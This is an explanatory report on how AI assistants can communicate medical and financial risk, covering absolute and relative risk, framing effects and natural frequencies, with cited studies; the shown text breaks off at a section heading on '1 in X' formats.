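# How AI assistants should communicate risk when answering consequential questions

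## What does a person need to know about a risk?

Risk communication is the practice of telling people what may follow from a choice and how likely each result is. Doctors do it before an operation, drug companies do it in package leaflets, and fund managers do it in investment documents. AI assistants such as ChatGPT now do a good deal of it too. In a poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, 32% of US adults had turned to a chatbot for health information in the previous year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). A Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults found that people want to learn about treatments and lab results, among other things, and that nearly all who use chatbots for health find the information helpful (Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). However, people can find an answer helpful without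 understanding it.

A consequential question is one whose answer may change a decision about health, money, legal rights or work, such as whether to take a medicine or sign a settlement. To decide sensibly, the person needs a few numbers and some idea of where they come from. A hypothetical medicine can illustrate most of these numbers.

### The arithmetic of one medicine

Suppose a 58-year-old asks an assistant whether to start a daily tablet that lowers the risk of heart attacks. Among 100 people like this one, 8 will have a heart attack in the next ten years if none of them take the tablet, and 6 will if they all do. The tablet also causes muscle problems in 1 person in 100.

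A probability is a number between 0 (impossible) and 1 (certain). A probability of 0.08 is the same as 8%, or 8 in 100 people, and a count of people out of a group is called a natural frequency. The baseline risk is the chance of an outcome, such as a heart attack, if the person does nothing new. The absolute risk change is the difference between the chance with a medicine and the chance without it, and the relative risk change is that difference as a share of the baseline. The number needed to treat is how many people must take the medicine for one of them to avoid a heart attack, and it equals 1 divided by the absolute risk change. The chance that something happens and the chance that it does not are complementary probabilities, which always add up to 100%.

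| Measure | Working | How an answer might put it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 8 ÷ 100 | "8 in 100 people like you have a heart attack within ten years" |
| Absolute risk change | 8% − 6% = 2 percentage points | "2 fewer people in 100 have one" |
| Relative risk change | 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 | "25% lower risk" |
| Number needed to treat | 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 | "50 people take it for ten years to prevent one heart attack" |
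| Complementary probabilities | 100 − 8 = 92; 100 − 6 = 94 | "94 in 100 avoid a heart attack, against 92 without it" |

Each row describes the same medicine. In the last row, the number of people who avoid a heart attack rises from 92 to 94, so the tablet makes avoiding one about 2% more likely, even though it makes having one 25% less likely. Both percentages are correct relative changes. If the tablet causes no heart attacks, then of 100 people who take it, 92 would have avoided a heart attack anyway, 6 have one despite the tablet, and 2 avoid one because of it, though nobody can tell which 2 of the 94 they are.

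The tablet causes muscle problems in 1 extra person in 100. This is the absolute increase in risk. The relative increase can't be calculated without knowing how many people would get muscle problems anyway. The same absolute increase would double the risk if 1 person in 100 would get them anyway, but raise it by only 4% if 25 in 100 would.

Real drugs have this problem too. Statins, the widely used cholesterol-lowering drugs that the invented tablet resembles, have a reputation for causing muscle pain. *Effect of statin therapy on muscle symptoms* (Reith, Baigent and colleagues, 2022) pooled the individual records of 123,940 people from 19 trials that compared a statin with a dummy pill without telling participants which they had. Over about four years, 27.1% of those on a statin reported muscle pain or weakness, compared with 26.6% of those on the dummy pill. It is therefore true of these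 trials that more than a quarter of people on statins reported muscle pain or weakness, but that fact alone is almost useless to someone deciding whether to take one.

A relative figure without its baseline is just as hard to use. Screening is often said to reduce the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25%. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer et al., 2007) translates this as 1 fewer death per 1,000 women, which implies a baseline of about 4 in 1,000. For the invented tablet, the same "25% lower" means 20 fewer heart attacks per 1,000 people, an absolute effect twenty times as large. A general practitioner interviewed for *A qualitative exploration of clinicians' strategies to communicate risks to patients* said that with the relative figure "you can impress a patient".

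### Two true answers

An assistant could tell the 58-year-old, "This medicine cuts your risk of a heart attack by a quarter, and 99 people in 100 get no muscle problems from it." It could also say, "Even if you take this every day for ten years, there is a 98% chance that it won't spare you a heart attack, and it can cause muscle problems." Every statement in both answers is true, but the first would incline most people to take the medicine and the second would incline them not to.

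The first answer gives the benefit as a relative change and the harm as the share of people who avoid it. The second gives the benefit as the share of people who gain nothing and gives no number for the harm, so the reader has to guess its size. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* reports that public health communicators often give no numbers for a treatment's effect, and when they do, they often choose relative risks, which make small effects look large. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk* reports that clinicians are more willing to prescribe a drug that halves the risk of death than one that lowers it from 2% to 1%, although both descriptions can fit the same drug. Other experiments test whether it matters if an answer counts the people who avoid an outcome or the people who suffer it.

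A third answer might be: "Of 100 people like you, about 8 have a heart attack in the next ten years without this medicine and about 6 with it. About 1 in 100 gets muscle problems because of it." These figures alone don't make an answer balanced, but a reader can use them to work out every figure in the table with a little arithmetic. Neither of the other two answers allows this. The first omits both the baseline and the absolute change. The second gives enough information to work out the absolute change (100 − 98 = 2) but not the baseline.

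### Whose risk, over how long, and how bad

A risk of "8 in 100" means little without a time horizon, the period over which the outcome may happen. If heart attacks were spread evenly over the ten years, the tablet would lower the risk in any one year from about 8 to about 6 in 1,000, and the number needed to treat for one year would be about 500, compared with 50 for ten years.

Benefits and harms can also build up at different rates. In the statin trials, Reith and colleagues found about 11 extra reports of muscle pain or weakness per 1,000 people in the first year and no clear excess after that. The benefit grows for as long as treatment lasts. Among people who have not yet had vascular disease, each 1 mmol/L cut in LDL cholesterol prevents about 25 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 1,000 people over five years. If those were spread evenly, about 5 would be prevented in the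 first year, roughly half the number of extra muscle complaints. Over the full five years, there would be more than twice as many prevented events as extra complaints. An answer that reports the harm over one period and the benefit over another should make that clear.

A person also needs to know the reference class, the group of people or cases a figure comes from. A 30% chance of rain tomorrow means that it rains on about 3 in 10 days with conditions like tomorrow's. A listener who does not know this may expect rain for 30% of the day. The phrase "people like you" in the invented example is also vague about the reference class. The people in the placebo-controlled statin trials had an average age of 63, 28% were women, and 48% already had vascular disease. Among people with existing vascular disease, the same cut in cholesterol prevents about 50 events per 1,000 over five years, twice as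 many as among people without it.

The relative reduction, about a quarter, is similar across a wide range of patients, so someone who knows their own baseline risk can apply the trial's figure to it. For a person with a 16 in 100 chance of a heart attack, a 25% cut means 4 fewer heart attacks per 100 such people and a number needed to treat of 25. But everyone belongs to many groups at once (smokers, women of 58, people with a healthy diet), each with its own baseline, and there is no rule for choosing the single right one. A narrower group resembles the person more closely, though there is usually less data about it.

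Severity is how bad the outcome is if it happens. "Muscle problems" could mean a week of aching or lasting damage. The extra muscle pain in the statin trials was mostly mild. Myopathy, which is substantial muscle damage, occurs in roughly one extra person per 10,000 a year. *Communicating with Patients about Harms and Risks* treats intensity, timing and reversibility as parts of an outcome's nature. It separately lists the outcome's probability, its importance to the person and ways to prevent or lessen it.

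One way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them, as safety engineers do with a risk matrix, but courts have been more cautious. Nadine Montgomery, a Scottish woman with diabetes, had a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal birth. Her doctor did not mention this because the chance of grave injury to the baby was very small. The baby was born with serious disabilities. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make patients aware of "material" risks, meaning risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider significant, or that the doctor knows or should know this patient would. The lower courts had looked at the tiny chance of grave injury. The Supreme Court pointed out that stuck shoulders are a major emergency in themselves, and the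 chance of that was about one in ten. Which outcome a probability refers to can matter as much as the probability itself. The judges added that percentages alone cannot determine how significant a risk is, so the doctor has to talk with the patient. A roofer and a retired accountant, for example, could reasonably weigh the same muscle problem differently.

A risk figure may be inaccurate. The estimate of 11 extra muscle reports per 1,000 has a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 16 (Reith et al.), which is, loosely, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. The interval accounts only for chance. The study may also have measured the wrong thing, or its participants may differ from the person asking.

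Outside medicine, this last kind of uncertainty often dominates. The same terms apply. The baseline for an investment is what happens if the money stays where it is, and for a settlement offer it is what happens if the claim goes on. But there is no equivalent of a clinical trial on a large group of near-identical claimants, so when a lawyer puts the chance of winning at 60%, the number is a judgement. An assistant that repeats it in the same tone as a clinical trial result hides that difference.

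### A leaflet and an assistant

People have long had most of this information from fixed documents. In the European Union, every medicine comes with a package leaflet. According to the European Medicines Agency's *What is a Package Leaflet*, the company drafts the leaflet, then national assessors, the agency and patients review it in several rounds, and user testing adds a further check. Everyone gets the same text. An assistant can ask the 58-year-old about smoking, blood pressure and work, pick the baseline that fits, explain it again in other terms, and word each answer differently. But nobody checks the text before the person reads it, and the next person with the same question may get the harm as a percentage, or without any number.

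An assistant can check an official source and still get a risk wrong. In *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels*, Reith, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) searched blinded trials for evidence of 66 side effects listed on official statin labels, excluding muscle problems and diabetes. They found support for four. An assistant that repeated those labels would mislead people about most of the rest, including depression and disturbed sleep.

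Assistants can take a user's circumstances into account, but they don't do so reliably. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 15,555 real health conversations from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and had another AI model grade their safety. When the grader was shown what users had revealed in earlier chats, it rated as unsafe about one in four of the conversations that had looked safe in isolation. The grader was not a clinician, and its scores measure risk rather than actual injuries, but in most of the harmful cases the missing fact was already in the conversation history. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in both health and finance, using invented user profiles and three 2025 models. For the most vulnerable users, safety scores fell from 5 to 3 out of 7 when the grader could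 see their circumstances. The gap did not close when the questions included the details people said they would normally disclose, so an assistant probably has to ask for what it needs to know.

The reader should therefore understand the answer, and its wording should not push the decision. Understanding here means objective comprehension, which readers show by correctly saying how many people in 100 the tablet helps. This is a harder test than asking them whether the answer was clear. Wording has pushed the decision if someone would take the tablet after reading "a quarter lower" but refuse it after reading "2 fewer in 100". A reader may understand an answer perfectly well and still be pushed by it if its selection of facts is one-sided.

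Montgomery's doctor didn't mention the risk partly because she expected women who knew about it to choose a caesarean, which she thought, perhaps sincerely, was against their interests. An assistant can still recommend the tablet and give its reasons, because the person can argue with those reasons. But they will find it much harder to argue with the assistant's choice of "a quarter" over "2 in 100" if they see only one of those figures.

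## Does it matter whether an outcome is described as a gain or a loss?

An assistant describing the invented tablet can say that 94 people in 100 avoid a heart attack or that 6 in 100 have one. The choice often matters, even though each figure implies the other. A framing effect is a change in judgement or choice when people get the same facts as losses instead of gains. Psychologists have measured such effects for more than forty years.

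### The 600-lives problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 people to imagine that the US was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. Program A would save 200 people. Program B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people (72%) chose A. A separate group chose between the same programs described in terms of deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die, leaving the same 200 survivors as Program A. Under Program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose C.

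Both options save 200 people on average, so either choice is defensible. But someone who dislikes taking risks with lives should pick the certain option under either wording. The 50-point gap implies that at least about half of the respondents would have chosen differently if they had read the other version.

Ordinary decisions can have the same structure. Suppose someone with a £60,000 legal claim can accept an offer of £20,000 now or go to court with a one-in-three chance of winning the full amount. An assistant could describe accepting the offer as gaining £20,000 or as giving up £40,000.

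### Why losses invite gambles

Kahneman and Tversky explained the reversal with prospect theory, which they had published in 1979. The theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and that each further life or pound counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 600 people feels better than saving 200, but not three times better. In the 1992 version of the theory, the subjective value of a gain of x is x^0.88, and that of a loss of x is −2.25 × x^0.88. The table applies the exponent to the 600-lives problem.

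| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Gamble ÷ certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.88 ≈ 106 | ⅓ × 600^0.88 ≈ 93 | 0.88 |
| Deaths | 400^0.88 ≈ 195 | ⅔ × 600^0.88 ≈ 186 | 0.95 |

In the top row, the gamble is worth about 0.88 times as much as the certain gain, so we would expect people to play safe. In the bottom row, the gamble feels about 0.95 times as bad as the certain loss, so we would expect them to gamble. The multiplier of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. The table leaves it out because it would scale both numbers in the bottom row equally. The curve alone therefore produces the reversal. Loss aversion matters more when a single option contains both gains and losses, such as a tablet that prevents heart attacks but causes muscle pain.

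The theory is less exact than this arithmetic suggests. Taken literally, it predicts that everyone will follow the pattern, yet 28% of the first group and 22% of the second did not. The 1992 version also includes a rule for how people weigh probabilities, which leads it to predict the opposite pattern when probabilities are small. That would matter for medicines, since many side effects are rare. However, *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports that a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found no such reversal.

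According to fuzzy-trace theory, a rival account, people mostly ignore the numbers. They reduce the options to "some people are saved" and "some are saved or nobody is", and prefer the certain one. When the options are described in terms of deaths, "some people die" sounds worse than "some die or nobody does", so they gamble. The two theories differ on whether the information a description leaves out matters, which becomes important when an answer gives both wordings.

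### Three kinds of framing, and how large each effect is

In *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) sorted framing experiments into three kinds, which cleared up some apparent contradictions between the experiments' results. The settlement and the tablet can illustrate these kinds.

| Kind | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Risky-choice framing: a certain option against a gamble | "If you accept, you get £20,000 for certain" | "If you accept, you give up £40,000 for certain" |
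| Attribute framing: one feature of one thing | "94 in 100 people who take it avoid a heart attack" | "6 in 100 people who take it have a heart attack" |
| Goal framing: the result of acting or not acting | "If you take it, you lower your risk" | "If you don't take it, you miss a chance to lower your risk" |

In goal framing, both wordings recommend the same action, and researchers ask which one persuades better.

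Risky-choice framing has the strongest evidence. Researchers usually report its size as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. In a 1998 meta-analysis of about 30,000 participants, Kühberger found an average d of 0.31. Twenty years later, Steiger and Kühberger repeated the analysis, corrected for publication bias (journals' tendency to publish positive results and leave out null ones), and found a d of 0.52. The increase was surprising because such corrections normally shrink an effect.

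Large replications that reported every result support the higher figure. Kühberger cites a d of 0.60 from the Many Labs project, which ran the same experiment in many laboratories, and a nearly identical effect among more than 100,000 people in 49 countries. That is roughly the difference between 36% and 64% of people choosing an option. Kühberger also reviews DeKay and colleagues (2022), who varied almost everything about the problem, including the probabilities and whether the stakes were people, money, animals or crops, and found an average gap of about 26 percentage points. So the effect is real, but Tversky and Kahneman's 50-point gap was about twice the usual size.

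Framing effects of this size also appear in moral judgements. McDonald et al. (2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an effect of d = 0.50 when different people saw each wording, though they also found signs of publication bias.

Most of these experiments use imaginary disasters, so respondents' choices have no real consequences for them. Experiments with real money are smaller and rarer, partly because few people are willing to risk losing their own. Kühberger and colleagues found the usual pattern with both real and hypothetical payoffs, but only when the sums were large. With small sums, people gambled regardless of the wording.

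The standard example of attribute framing is minced beef, which people rate as better when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat". A 2005 meta-analysis of 30 studies found an average effect of 0.26, though its method may have made the effect look too small. A 2021 meta-analysis of food studies found a large effect on people's attitudes (0.82) but almost none on what they intended to do (0.05), so someone may think better of the lean beef without being much more inclined to buy it.

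### Surgery or radiation

In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients with other illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Of 100 people who have surgery, 10 die during treatment, 32 are dead within a year and 66 within five years. Of 100 who have radiation, none die during treatment, 23 are dead within a year and 78 within five years. Surgery therefore carries an immediate risk but offers a better chance of living five years.

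Among people who read how many patients survive, 75% chose surgery, compared with 58% of those who read how many die. Physicians shifted in the same direction as everyone else. The researchers' explanation was that the difference between 0 and 10 deaths feels larger than the difference between 100 and 90 survivors. Unlike in the 600-lives problem, the gain wording made people more willing to take the riskier option, so the result looks more like attribute framing, with the survival figures making surgery seem more appealing.

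Some of this difference may come from people misunderstanding the numbers. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, repeated the experiment with 150 students of medicine, statistics and other subjects in Milan. In the survival version 81.3% chose surgery, compared with 20.0% in the mortality version. Several students complained about the arithmetic because they had read "10 will die", "32 will have died" and "66 will have died" as separate groups, which add up to 108 deaths among 100 patients. The survival figures are harder to misread this way, because the 68 people alive after a year are obviously among the 90 who survived the operation.

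Macchi and Zulato then changed the mortality version to say that 10 die during treatment, "22 more" within a year and "34 more" within five years. Of the people who read this version, 71.1% chose surgery, compared with 73.3% of those who read the survival version. In another experiment, all 430 participants read a mortality version. Of those given the original running totals, 17.0% chose surgery, compared with 68.5% of those given the "more" wording. About half of those who saw the running totals said the numbers were wrong.

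This shows that a table of deaths over time can mislead medical and statistics students, a problem an assistant can avoid by saying "22 more". It doesn't prove that a clear mortality figure has no framing effect. The comparison of 71.1% with 73.3% had only 45 people on each side, too few to rule out a gap as large as the 17 points McNeil and colleagues found.

### Messages that urge people to act

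Goal framing, which means stressing either the benefits of doing something or the harms of not doing it, has little effect. Health campaigns often assume that people respond more to the harms of skipping a screening test than to the benefits of having one. *The relative persuasiveness of gain-framed and loss-framed messages* (O'Keefe and Jensen, 2009) pooled 53 studies of messages that encourage people to get checked for disease. Loss-framed messages were more persuasive, but the difference amounted to a correlation of 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

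Akl, Oxman and colleagues (2011), in *Framing of health information messages*, reviewed attribute and goal framing for Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of health evidence. Loss wording made screening seem somewhat more effective, by 0.30 standard deviations. The difference in people's behaviour across 16 studies was 0.06, with a confidence interval that included zero. The reviewers concluded that both kinds of framing may have "little if any consistent effect" on health consumers' behaviour. They rated the evidence as low to moderate in quality, and they found no study that tested whether goal framing changes what people understand. A 2021 meta-analysis of 24 randomised trials on cancer prevention and detection, which Kühberger reviews, found only a short-lived advantage for loss wording in detection and no effect on attitudes or intentions.

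An assistant therefore can't expect to get someone to a screening appointment by dwelling on what they will lose. But these studies mostly measured whether a message led people to do something days or weeks later, such as book a test. A person who asks an assistant whether to accept a settlement may decide within a minute of reading the answer. That decision is closer to the 600-lives problem, where framing has large effects.

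### Are the two wordings really equivalent?

The psychologist David Mandel has argued that the wording of the 600-lives problem is ambiguous. "200 people will be saved" might mean "at least 200", and "400 people will die" might mean "at least 400". If people read the numbers that way, Program A could save more than 200 lives and Program C could save fewer than 200, so it is sensible to prefer A but reject C.

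The obvious test is to add the word "exactly". In Mandel's experiment, 58% chose the certain option in the lives version and 26% in the deaths version under the original wording. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap halved, but with about 38 people in each group, that could easily have been chance. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the procedure with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect despite the precise wording. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn also used "exactly" in a classroom version, where the split among his latest 250 students was 63% to 25%.

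Mandel also asked people how they read the numbers, and 64% said "at least". But the question came straight after the choice, so people may have been justifying their decision. Claus and Walch (2024), in *Numeral Modification and Framing Effects*, describe an earlier study by Claus that put unrelated tasks between the choice and the question. In that study, 79% reported a precise reading, and those people showed a framing effect too. Claus and Walch's own experiment, which used the word *genau* ("exactly") with 52 German speakers, again found a gap. The certain option was chosen by 51.9% when outcomes were described as lives saved and by 34.6% when they were described as deaths. In an attribute-framing task, 92.3% approved extra money for a research team after reading how many of its projects had succeeded, and 65.4% did so after reading how many had failed.

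Evidence from starlings, which don't interpret numerals, also counts against Mandel's explanation. In an experiment that Kühberger describes, birds used to getting either one food pellet or seven chose between a guaranteed four pellets and an even chance of two or six. Four pellets is a gain for a bird that expects one and a loss for a bird that expects seven, and the birds showed a framing effect comparable to the human one. The "at least" reading may contribute to the effect, but it can't be the main cause.

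Small words can change the effect of framing, though. Claus and Walch compared the German equivalents of "up to" and "at most", which set the same limit. With "up to", people showed the usual pattern of favouring the certain option more when it was described in terms of lives saved rather than lives lost. With "at most", the pattern reversed, probably because "at most 200 saved" draws attention to the people who are not saved. The words an assistant uses to hedge a number can therefore also affect how people see the outcome.

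### When a choice of words is evidence

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie make a different objection in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006). They accept that the two wordings are logically equivalent, but point out that speakers don't choose between them at random. People tend to call a cup "half empty" if it was full before, and "half full" if it was empty, so a listener who has noticed this habit can learn something true from the choice of words. They argue that a framing effect is irrational only if the two wordings are also "information equivalent", meaning that the listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice.

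Earlier experiments had shown that people give a bigger budget to a research team described as having 30 successes in 50 projects than to one described as having 20 failures in 50. Sher and McKenzie told participants that a team was either impressive or unimpressive and asked them to describe its record to a manager. Participants mentioned successes more often when the team was impressive. A manager who hears about successes therefore has a modest reason to think well of the team. Similarly, a doctor who says "85% survive" rather than "15% die" may be hinting that the treatment does better than the alternatives.

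Many people who show framing effects apparently don't mind, although Kahneman maintained that they wish they didn't show them. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, asked people whether a patient should be influenced by a doctor's choice between "80% cured" and "20% remain sick". Just over half said being influenced would be in the patient's interest, and reading arguments for or against made no significant difference.

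The argument works best for attribute framing. In the 600-lives problem, both programs are described in the same terms, so a speaker who talks about lives saved isn't obviously recommending one over the other. McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has shown what information the wording conveys there. They argue instead that a person's values may not settle the choice. Someone with no firm view on whether to gamble with 600 lives can choose A one day and D the next without either choice being a mistake.

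That may mean the person isn't being irrational, but the wording can still do harm. Wording probably has the most influence on close decisions, where a person's values pull both ways. Readers can also infer an opinion from wording only if the speaker has one and chooses words that fit it. If an assistant says "94 in 100 avoid a heart attack" in one conversation and "6 in 100 have one" in the next for no particular reason, a reader who treats the wording as advice will be responding to a recommendation the assistant didn't make.

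### Giving both figures

The simplest remedy is to state the gain and the loss together, which works well in risky choices. In the original problem, the certain option, "200 people will be saved", leaves out the other 400, while the gamble states both of its results. When Kühberger completed the certain option in a 1995 experiment ("200 saved and 400 not saved"), the framing effect disappeared. Druckman, in *Evaluating framing effects*, also gave one group both wordings at once and treated their answers as a baseline estimate of what people prefer when neither wording dominates. According to Kühberger, that group's choices showed no framing effect.

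Prospect theory doesn't explain why completing a sentence should have such a large effect, but accounts based on the gist or emotional tone of a description do. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* tested 81 combinations of more and less complete wordings on samples of 906 and 521 people. What the descriptions included explained much of the variation in people's choices, but a considerable framing effect remained.

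An assistant should present the gain and loss wordings together, because the wording can still affect people's choices when they see one version after the other. McKenzie and colleagues showed participants both versions of the disease problem in sequence. The certain option was chosen by 71% when the outcomes were described as lives saved and by 55% when they were described as deaths, and about one person in five changed their choice between versions. The analysis included only the 53% who passed a fairly hard comprehension question, so these were relatively careful readers.

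Giving both the positive and the negative figure in a sentence may not eliminate the effect of attribute framing. Gamliel and Kreiner (2013), in *Is a picture worth a thousand words?*, asked people at an Israeli train station whether they would recommend a driving instructor. The framing effect was 0.62 when people were given one figure, either "85% pass" or "15% fail". It was still 0.52 when they were given both figures and only the order differed.

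Gamliel and Kreiner then moved the numbers into a pie chart, next to a sentence saying that some students pass and some fail. When the chart coloured both slices equally strongly, the framing effect vanished. When it highlighted one slice and faded the other, a smaller effect of 0.36 remained, which was not statistically significant. Each version had fewer than 40 readers, so the difference between the charts is uncertain. In their first experiment, adding a chart that highlighted the same outcome as the text barely reduced the framing effect, which was 0.94 with the chart and 1.08 without it.

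A spoken answer can't include a chart, and the listener can't reread it, but *Looking at Both Sides of the Coin* (Kreiner and Gamliel, 2015) found that giving both figures reduced the framing effect in speech as well as in writing. An assistant that says "94 in 100 avoid a heart attack and 6 in 100 have one" still has to put one figure first, and the train-station experiment suggests that the order can matter almost as much as leaving one out.

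## Which ways of stating a probability do people understand?

Suppose an assistant wants to tell someone how many people taking the invented tablet have a heart attack. It can write 6%, 6 in 100, about 1 in 17, or "common". It can also draw 100 small figures and colour 6 of them, or leave out the 6% and say only that the tablet cuts the risk by a quarter. Researchers have compared these formats in hundreds of experiments, mostly about health.

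The largest attempt to bring the results together is Making Numbers Meaningful, a series of systematic reviews of research published up to 2020. It covers 316 articles on communicating probabilities to patients and the public. By then, the literature had become hard to review in full. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025), in *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*, note that a major 2021 review gave only a narrative account of selected topics.

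In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) group experiments by what readers had to do with a number, such as find it on the page, remember it or calculate with it. A format that helps with one task can hinder another. The reviewers rate the evidence for each comparison as strong, moderate, weak or insufficient, depending on how credible the experiments are and how well they agree. They don't average effect sizes, so a "strong" rating means the result is dependable, but the effect may be small.

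### What a positive test means

The best-known argument for natural frequencies comes from problems about medical tests. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test for it comes back positive for 90% of people who have it and 9% of people who don't. How likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease?

The tempting answer is 90%. The correct one takes Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. It divides the chance of being ill and testing positive by the total chance of testing positive:

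(0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 ÷ 0.0981 ≈ 9%

The same problem can be stated with 1,000 people instead. Ten of them are ill, and 9 of those test positive. Of the 990 who are healthy, about 89 also test positive. So about 98 people test positive, and 9 of them are ill, which is again about 9%.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, showed why counts are easier to reason with than percentages. The counts already reflect how rare the disease is, so the reader only has to compare the number of ill people who test positive with the number of all people who test positive. With percentages, the reader has to multiply to account for the disease's 1% prevalence. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* describes a more ambitious hypothesis, that human minds are tuned to frequencies because people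 learn about the world by meeting cases one at a time. The simpler arithmetic could explain the benefit even if this hypothesis is wrong.

The counts have to come from a single group of people. If an answer says that 90 in 100 ill people test positive and 9 in 100 healthy people do, each count starts from its own 100 people, so the reader can't see how few people are ill and has to multiply again. For this reason, Ancker and colleagues reserve the term "natural frequencies" for linked counts from one group, and call a lone "6 in 100" a rate. Many other writers use the term for both, which has made the evidence look more contradictory than it is.

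Natural frequencies, which state probabilities as linked counts, help a great deal, but most people still get the problem wrong. McDowell and Jacobs set out to reconcile twenty years of these experiments in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (2016). In their full meta-analysis, published in 2017, 4% of people solved such problems when given probabilities and 24% when given natural frequencies.

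Doctors interpret test results more accurately when the problem uses natural frequencies (counts of people) instead of probabilities. When researchers gave 24 experienced physicians the probabilities for a bowel cancer test, their estimates of the chance that a patient with a positive result had cancer ranged from 1% to 99%. The right answer was about 5%. *Communicating study results to our patients* reports that only 1 of the 24 got it right, compared with 16 of 24 when the problem used natural frequencies. Across four diagnostic problems, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that 46% of physicians' answers were correct with natural frequencies.

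Odds are another shortcut. In the example, the odds of being ill before the test are 1 to 99. A positive result is ten times as common among ill people as among healthy ones (90% against 9%), so the odds after a positive test are 10 to 99, which is again a probability of about 9%. This takes only one multiplication, but in a 2025 trial, *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, fewer students were right with odds than with natural frequencies (21.6% against 36.2% of the 329 medical and psychology students who tried both). The advantage of natural frequencies was smaller among students who had never seen such a problem before, and there was no clear difference among the psychology students alone.

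### When percentages do as well

Most people who ask about a medicine want to know the chance of an outcome, such as a heart attack, with the medicine and without it. Understanding this doesn't require Bayes' rule, and counts lose most of their advantage for this simpler task.

Woloshin and Schwartz published the main experiment on this question, a large randomised trial, in 2011. They showed people a drug facts box, which is a table of a medicine's benefits and harms. Different versions gave the probabilities as percentages, counts out of a fixed number of people, counts out of varying numbers, or percentages and counts together. Ancker and colleagues report that readers of the percentage-only version were best at finding individual risks in the table. Those readers were also best at answering questions about the difference between two risks, according to Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues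 (2025) in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*.

This seems to conflict with *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*, a second Cochrane review that Akl, Oxman and colleagues published in 2011. It found that people understood natural frequencies better than percentages by 0.69 standard deviations, a fairly large difference. But that result concerned diagnostic and screening tests, where linked counts save the reader several steps, so it doesn't show that "6 in 100" is clearer than "6%".

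The results fit together better when they are separated by task.

| What the reader has to do | Percentages or counts? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Find or remember one risk | No consistent winner | Insufficient: experiments conflict |
| Judge how large one risk is | No difference | Strong |
| Answer questions about the difference between two risks | Percentages | Weak: one large trial |
| Pick the more effective of several treatments | Counts | Weak: small student samples |
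| Calculate the difference between two risks | Counts | Strong: four of five findings |
| Work out what a positive test means | Linked counts from one group | 24% correct against 4% in McDowell and Jacobs's meta-analysis |

Counts are best when the reader has to calculate, while percentages are at least as good for reading a figure off a table. One reason may be that percentages always use the same denominator, whereas someone comparing "3 in 1,000" with "2 in 100" can easily think the first is larger. Ancker and colleagues found that people calculate better when denominators match, so an answer that uses counts should give them all out of 100 or all out of 1,000.

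Extra decimal places make a percentage harder to remember. In an experiment by Witteman and colleagues, people remembered their risk of cancer best when it was a whole number, and recall got worse with each added decimal place, up to three. An assistant that calculates a risk of 6.137% should usually say "about 6%", which also avoids suggesting more precision than the data support.

An outcome may sometimes seem more or less likely when its probability is given as a count rather than a percentage. The strong rating in the second row is based on six findings, five of which showed no significant difference in how likely the outcome seemed. In the sixth, counts made it seem less likely, but the counts were in running text and the percentages in a table, so the layout may explain the result. However, a 2026 study, *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*,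 found that counts made side effects seem more likely than percentages did in three of its four scenarios. The gap was wider for more frequent side effects.

People's opinions of a format are a poor guide to how well they understand it. In *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions*, Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009) compared several ways of describing the benefit of statins and concluded that natural frequencies were probably the most suitable. They relied largely on participants' own reports of their understanding and satisfaction, which can't settle which format people understand best. Woloshin and Schwartz tested comprehension with factual questions.

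### The trouble with "1 in X"

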